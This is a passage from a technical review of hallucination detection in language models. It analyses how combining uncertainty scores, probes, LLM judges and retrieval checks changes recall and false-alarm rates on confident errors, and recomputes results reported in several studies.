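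Obeso and colleagues avoid the most serious form of this problem because they used the labels to train and test probes and uncertainty scores, none of which search the web. They also took their TriviaQA labels from reference answers. A person checked 50 details and agreed with the annotator on 84% of them, but that person also searched the web and could have found the same wrong pages, so the check was not fully independent.

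Letting the annotator skip unclear claims makes the remaining labels more accurate. In *Thinking to Recall* (2026), Gemini-2.5-Flash used search to check facts in models' written reasoning and could abstain. On a small sample, human evaluation found it about 100% accurate on the facts it classified. However, the facts it skipped may well include many obscure ones, and a test without them can't measure how often a retrieval verifier would wrongly flag obscure but true claims.

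## Does combining methods cover errors that each one misses?

A detector with low recall can still be worth adding to a system if it catches errors that nothing else does. Union recall measures this. It is the share of errors that at least one detector flags:

union recall = 1 − P(every detector misses).

For two detectors A and B, the probability on the right is

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A misses).

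If detectors miss errors independently, detector B's miss rate is the same on the errors detector A misses as on all errors. Three detectors that each catch half of all errors would then together catch 87.5% of them (1 − 0.5³).

Some errors are hard for every detector. Suppose 60% of a model's errors vary and 40% repeat, and each of three detectors catches 80% of the varying errors and 5% of the repeated ones, for a recall of 50%. Even if their misses are independent within each group, together they catch 99% of the varying errors but only 14% of the repeated ones, or 65% of all errors. The second and third detectors mostly add varying errors that the first one missed.

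*The Detectability Gap* (2026) reports that repeated errors were harder to detect than varying ones, both with a signal based on agreement between random seeds and with one based on the trajectory within a single run.

### Agreement and P(True) on 205 errors

*DECK* reports that Llama-3-8B got 205 of 500 TriviaQA questions wrong. The agreement score flagged 142 of these errors, P(True) flagged 147, and 51 were flagged by only one of the two. The paper doesn't report how many errors were flagged by at least one score, but these counts imply (142 + 147 + 51)/2 = 170, or 83%. Both scores flagged 119 errors, and neither flagged 35.

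If the misses had been independent, about 18 errors would have gone undetected by both scores. The actual number was nearly twice that. P(True) missed 28% of all errors but 56% of the errors that agreement missed.

The false-alarm rates also have to be derived. Over all 500 answers, agreement flagged 200, P(True) flagged 211, and the two methods disagreed on 115. Excluding the errors leaves 295 correct answers, of which agreement flagged 58, P(True) flagged 64, and the two disagreed on 64. At least one method therefore flagged (58 + 64 + 64)/2 = 93 correct answers. The false-alarm rate was 20% for agreement, 22% for P(True), and 32% for the union.

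A fair test compares methods at equal false-alarm rates, because a looser threshold on agreement alone would also catch more errors. *DECK* set each score's threshold where Youden's J (recall minus false-alarm rate) is highest on these answers, at about 0.50 for both scores. At a false-alarm rate of 32%, neither score alone can therefore have a recall above about 82%. The union's recall of 83% is only one or two percentage points above this limit, or three to four errors.

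That is the smallest possible gain. If scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, agreement alone would catch about 78% at that false-alarm rate, so the union would add 5 points. Either way, the real benefit is much smaller than the rise from 69% to 83%.

The 35 errors that neither score flagged are the Entrenched ones, so recovering them at these thresholds takes a third kind of evidence. The GPT-4o judge flagged only four of them. The disagreement counts in *DECK* also give the union recall of every combination:

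| Detectors | Errors flagged, of 205 | Recall on all errors |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 142 | 69% |
| P(True) | 147 | 72% |
| GPT-4o judge | 137 | 67% |
| Agreement or judge | 163 | 80% |
| P(True) or judge | 167 | 81% |
| Agreement or P(True) | 170 | 83% |
| Any of the three | 174 | 85% |

If the three detectors missed errors independently, all three would have missed only about 6 of the same errors, but they missed 31. Their combined false-alarm rate is unknown, but it is at least 32% and could exceed 50% if the judge mostly flagged correct answers that the two scores had not flagged.

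### Averaging scores before setting a threshold

A union of flags ignores how close each score was to its threshold. If an error scores just below the thresholds of two detectors, the union misses it, but a weighted average of the scores might catch it.

*DECK* tested this by choosing the best judge on half of the questions and measuring several combinations on the other half. These are AUROCs on all errors:

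| Questions | Model | Best judge alone | Judge + token-level score | Judge + agreement | Weighted average of three top scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama-3-8B | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| TriviaQA | GPT-4o | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| TriviaQA | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| HaluEval | Llama-3-8B | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| HaluEval | GPT-4o | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
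| HaluEval | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| PopQA | Llama-3-8B | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| PopQA | GPT-4o | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| PopQA | Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The best combination beat the judge in every row, though on HaluEval by at most about 0.03. No single recipe was best throughout.

The first row is weak evidence that averaging helps with confident errors. If 17% of the errors in the test half were Entrenched, as in the full set, an overall AUROC of 0.94 requires an AUROC of at least 0.64 on Entrenched errors, even assuming perfect detection of all the others. But the 0.94 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.03, and at the lower end the bound drops to 0.46, so detection of Entrenched errors could also be no better than chance.

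### Why disagreement isn't coverage

*DECK* measures how well two detectors complement each other by C_H, the share of errors that exactly one of them catches. For agreement and P(True) in the example, C_H = 51/205 = 0.249. Over all pairs of detector types, models and question sets, C_H ranges from 0.044 to 0.571.

C_H is related to union recall by

union recall = (recall of A + recall of B + C_H)/2,

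so it can't show coverage without the two recalls. Suppose A catches 80% of errors and B catches 23%, all of which A also catches. C_H is then 0.57, which looks like strong complementarity, but B adds nothing.

The highest value in the study, from the token-level score and the judge on Gemini-2.5-Flash's 84 TriviaQA errors, is largely a case of this kind. The two disagreed on 48 errors, and 34 of those (about 71%) were in the Confabulation cell, where the agreement score and the token-level score both flag every error by definition. The judge therefore missed all 34, while both other scores caught them. *DECK* acknowledges that the three types of detector were more independently uncertain on Gemini's answers "rather than more complementarily correct".

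*DECK* draws the opposite conclusion from a similar result on PopQA. Agreement and the judge gave different verdicts on 79 of GPT-4o's 152 errors there (52%), and 70% of those 79, or about 55, were in the Confabulation cell. *DECK* calls this its clearest evidence that the methods complement each other more as scale increases, arguing that an independent judge can help in that cell and agreement can't. That contradicts the paper's own definition of the cell, which is errors that agreement flagged and the judge missed.

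Su, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models*, use similar measures to compare detectors that rely on a model's own signals with detectors that retrieve documents. They ran 13 of the first type and four of the second on the same answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, then averaged three quantities over pairs of detectors:

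- disagreement, the share of answers that exactly one of the two classifies correctly;
- oracle gain, the share that the more accurate detector gets wrong and the other gets right;
- error correction, the probability that one detector is right when the other is wrong, averaged over both directions.

For comparison, the last row of the table shows the calculated result of pairing a detector that is right 70% of the time with a coin flip.

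| Pair | Disagreement | Oracle gain | Error correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two internal detectors | 0.315 | 0.118 | 0.503 |
| Two retrieval detectors | 0.379 | 0.102 | 0.496 |
| One of each | 0.428 | 0.144 | 0.634 |
| 70% detector and a coin flip | 0.500 | 0.150 | 0.600 |

Su and colleagues infer from the third row that the two types are "genuinely complementary". Mixed pairs do have different failures from pairs of one type. But a coin flip gets similar values even though it provides no information, because an oracle that always picks the correct detector can use even random verdicts. A real system needs a rule for choosing between detectors, so the better test is whether a combined score ranks answers more accurately.

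### Semantic entropy plus a correctness probe

Phillips and colleagues built such a score from semantic entropy and a probe trained to predict correctness. They fitted a logistic regression with two inputs:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·u + b·v + c)),

where u is the entropy, v is the probe's estimate that the answer is wrong, and a, b and c are fitted constants. If two answers both have zero entropy, the one with the higher v gets the higher risk, provided that b is positive. The two scores are only moderately correlated, which left room for a gain.

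Each cell gives the AUROC on all errors for semantic entropy alone, then for the combination:

| Model | TriviaQA | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.884 / 0.863 | 0.737 / 0.702 | 0.688 / 0.666 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.844 / 0.910 | 0.717 / 0.722 | 0.648 / 0.681 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.752 / 0.785 | 0.777 / 0.761 | 0.701 / 0.789 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.823 / 0.796 | 0.811 / 0.791 | 0.772 / 0.628 |

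Combining the probe with semantic entropy beat the probe alone in all 12 pairings, but beat semantic entropy alone in only five. Compared with semantic entropy alone, the combination's average over models was higher on TriviaQA and slightly lower on the two medical sets. Phillips and colleagues describe the gains as consistent, which better fits their results for the token-probability score, a method that takes less compute. Adding the probe to that score raised its AUROC in ten of the 12 pairings.

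A well-fitted combination shouldn't do much worse than one of its inputs, because the regression could give the other a weight of zero. This combination probably did worse because the researchers fitted the probe and the regression on the same 700 answers. A probe with thousands of activations as input can nearly memorise 700 labels, so its scores look more reliable in training than they are on new answers, and the regression gives them too much weight. The results for Ministral on MedicalQA fit this explanation, as the combination's 0.628 is closer to the probe's 0.569 than to the entropy score's 0.772. Phillips and colleagues acknowledge a mild bias from this design. Fitting the regression on probe scores for held-out answers would avoid it.

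The results on BioASQ are more encouraging for confident errors. With Ministral-8B, adding the probe reduced the lowest error rate, which had stayed above 15% with entropy-based scores alone. Adding the probe to token probability cut the average gap between target and actual error rates from 18.7 to 7.0 percentage points, but the probe alone had a gap of 7.3. Adding it to semantic entropy cut the gap only from 7.1 to 6.1.

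For the same model and questions, adding the probe to semantic entropy lowered AUROC from 0.811 to 0.791 but improved the excess area under the risk–coverage curve, which fell from 0.132 to 0.114. This area measures the trade-off between the number of accepted answers and their error rate, and lower is better. It gives extra weight to the answers ranked safest, so we would expect both changes if the probe improved the ranking of low-entropy answers and worsened the ranking of the others. With only 150 test questions, however, both changes could be due to chance.

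The main exception was MedicalQA, where adding the probe to semantic entropy increased the average gap between target and actual error rates from 41 to 49 points. Phillips and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the questions, which made the probe hard to calibrate. The models got only 17% to 23% of them right. Some of these large gaps also come from systems that declined every question, because the metric then substitutes the model's overall error rate.

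### Four spread scores at one false-alarm rate

A simple union, which flags an answer if any of its detectors does, can have a false alarm rate as high as the sum of its detectors' rates. Four detectors that each flag 10% of correct answers could together flag up to 40%. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) adapts a statistical procedure that keeps the combined rate at a chosen level.

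It first converts each score into a p-value using a calibration set of questions that the model answers correctly:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (1 + size of the calibration set).

If 19 of 1,000 calibration questions score at least as high as the new one, p is 20/1,001, or about 0.02. The procedure then sorts the p-values and compares each with its own threshold. For four scores and a 10% target, the thresholds are roughly 0.012, 0.024, 0.036 and 0.048. One very unusual score is enough for a flag, and so are several moderately unusual ones. For example, p-values of 0.020, 0.022, 0.2 and 0.5 lead to a flag because the second is below 0.024, although the first is above 0.012. (In their experiments, the researchers adjusted these thresholds to get an actual false-alarm rate of 10%.)

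One combined score uses two forms of semantic entropy and two measures of similarity between sampled answers, and was tested on four models. On TriviaQA, its recall was 82% to 91% at a 10% false-alarm rate. This beat the best single score for three models, but by no more than 1.4 points. On CoQA, which consists of conversational questions about a passage, the combination was 0.4 to 4.4 points below the best single score for every model. The combination is still useful because users don't have to know in advance which single score will work. For example, word overlap between samples had the highest recall for two models on CoQA, but only 30% to 57% recall on TriviaQA.

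These recalls don't apply to confident errors. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli drew 20 samples per question and counted it as answered correctly only if at least 18 samples overlapped enough with the reference answer. A question the model got right 17 times out of 20 therefore counted as a hallucination, and disagreement among samples is a good way to find such questions.

All four scores also measure the spread of the same samples. If a model gives the same wrong answer in the same words 20 times, each score takes its lowest possible risk value. Every calibration score is at least as high, so all four p-values equal 1 and the answer passes. The procedure controls false alarms well, but it can't catch an error when none of the scores shows any sign of it.

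### When every output-based score fails

All the output-based scores in *DECK* were weak on the unanswerable questions from SelfAware. For GPT-4o, 13 of the 15 scores had an AUROC below 0.5, and the best, from the Claude judge, reached 0.528. The AUROC of P(True) was 0.675 on TriviaQA but 0.331 on SelfAware.

Reversing P(True) would give 0.669, but the reversed score would do worse than chance on TriviaQA. A system would have to identify which questions are unanswerable before it could use the original or reversed score appropriately.

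Combining scores didn't help. Across the three models, the best judge alone and the three combinations had AUROCs between 0.41 and 0.61 on held-out questions. *DECK* states that no choice of weights gives an AUROC outside this range, though it lists only these four strategies. The 0.61, for Llama-3-8B, has a margin of error of about 0.13 because the test half contained only 18 responses marked correct.

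The grading only checks for listed phrases such as "I don't know", which limits what we can conclude from this failure. It counts "Philosophers still disagree about that" as a fabrication and "I don't know why people doubt it, but the answer is 1742" as correct. The 90.6% of GPT-4o's responses labeled confident fabrications in the paper may therefore include some sensible replies.

The rule also means that a detector could get a perfect AUROC by searching each response for the same list of phrases. The scores failed to detect the absence of a refusal, so the result doesn't show that a combination would also fail on ordinary confident errors. *DECK* proposes sending out-of-scope questions to refusal or retrieval before scoring any answer, but then the problem becomes recognising those questions.

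### Combining different kinds of evidence

Retrieval brings in information that a model's output doesn't contain, so it should be a better partner for an uncertainty score than another uncertainty score. Su and colleagues combined an entropy score, adjusted for answer length, with a language model that checks each answer against retrieved Wikipedia passages. These are AUROCs on all errors in three sets of factual questions:

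| Questions | Model | Entropy | Retrieval check | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Natural Questions | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Natural Questions | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| PopQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| PopQA | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.71 |

The combination beat both of its parts in five of the six rows, by 0.02 to 0.07. In the sixth, PopQA with Llama, the retrieval check was no better than chance, and adding it made the entropy score worse. On multi-step questions, the same combination beat both parts in only one of six cases.

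This is better evidence of complementarity than the oracle figures, but it doesn't show that the gain comes from catching confident errors. Su and colleagues found that internal detectors often raise false alarms when a model words a correct answer in different ways. A retrieval check that finds support for such an answer lowers its estimated risk, which raises AUROC without catching any more errors.

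Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, come closer to separating these effects. Their detector resembles a relation test, but it removes parts of the question instead of rewording it. In one example, a model has to choose between Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart as the musician who was with Warner Bros. Records but not associated with the All-Stars. It picks Clapton, although he was associated with the All-Stars, perhaps because it links him strongly with the record label. The detector works in three steps:

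1. Blank out each keyword in turn and measure how much the model's preference between its answer and an alternative changes.
2. Remove an influential keyword and repeat the measurements on the rest of the question.
3. Give both sets of measurements to a classifier trained on answers marked right or wrong.

If a misleading keyword caused the error, removing it should shift the model towards the right answer, whereas removing a keyword that supports an originally right answer should mostly leave the model undecided.

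On TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B, this detector had an AUROC of 0.949, compared with 0.840 for the SAPLMA probe, 0.823 for the better of two evidence checks and 0.708 for semantic entropy. Tong and colleagues also sorted the errors by apparent cause and put 47.6% under "wrong knowledge", where a model settles on a false association that it may repeat confidently. If that share applies to the answers used to test the detector, its AUROC on those errors was at least (0.949 − 0.524)/0.476 = 0.89, which is the value if it ranked every other error perfectly. The same calculation gives a minimum of 0.66 for the probe.

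A value of 0.89 would be surprisingly high for errors of this kind, because the theory behind the detector predicts that it works best when the model has the right knowledge but the question distracts it. Only 11.2% of the TriviaQA errors were in that category. The comparison with an alternative answer may partly explain such a high value. If the alternative to a wrong answer is the reference answer, the detector gets a hint that a user with an open question couldn't supply. The category also differs from a confident stratum, because its errors don't have to pass a fixed test of agreement or token probability.

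Tong and colleagues tested combinations of methods on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A combination of keyword removal and other signals reached an AUROC of 0.821, compared with 0.806 for the best single detector, which used internal activations. These scores again cover all errors, not just confidently wrong answers.

No published evaluation appears to have run a probe, a retrieval check and a relation test on the same set of confident errors and counted how many at least one of them catches. The closest result is for Julka's two document checks on repeated errors, where at least one check caught 134 of 141 (95%). The 7 that both missed are about as many as we would expect if the checks missed errors independently, but their false-alarm rate was so high that the 95% means little. Tan and colleagues combined probes on two models and tested the combination on self-consistent errors,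 but they reported AUROC rather than the share of errors that at least one probe caught.

A count of this kind would need a fixed limit on false alarms, shared among the detectors. Suppose three detectors each have an AUROC of 0.81 on confident errors, about the same as Tan and colleagues' probes, with normally distributed scores. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, one detector alone catches 34% of the errors. Splitting the 5% equally among the three lowers each detector's false-alarm rate to 1.7% and its recall to 19%. Together, they catch more errors than the single detector (46%) if their misses are independent, but fewer (19%) if they all miss the same errors.
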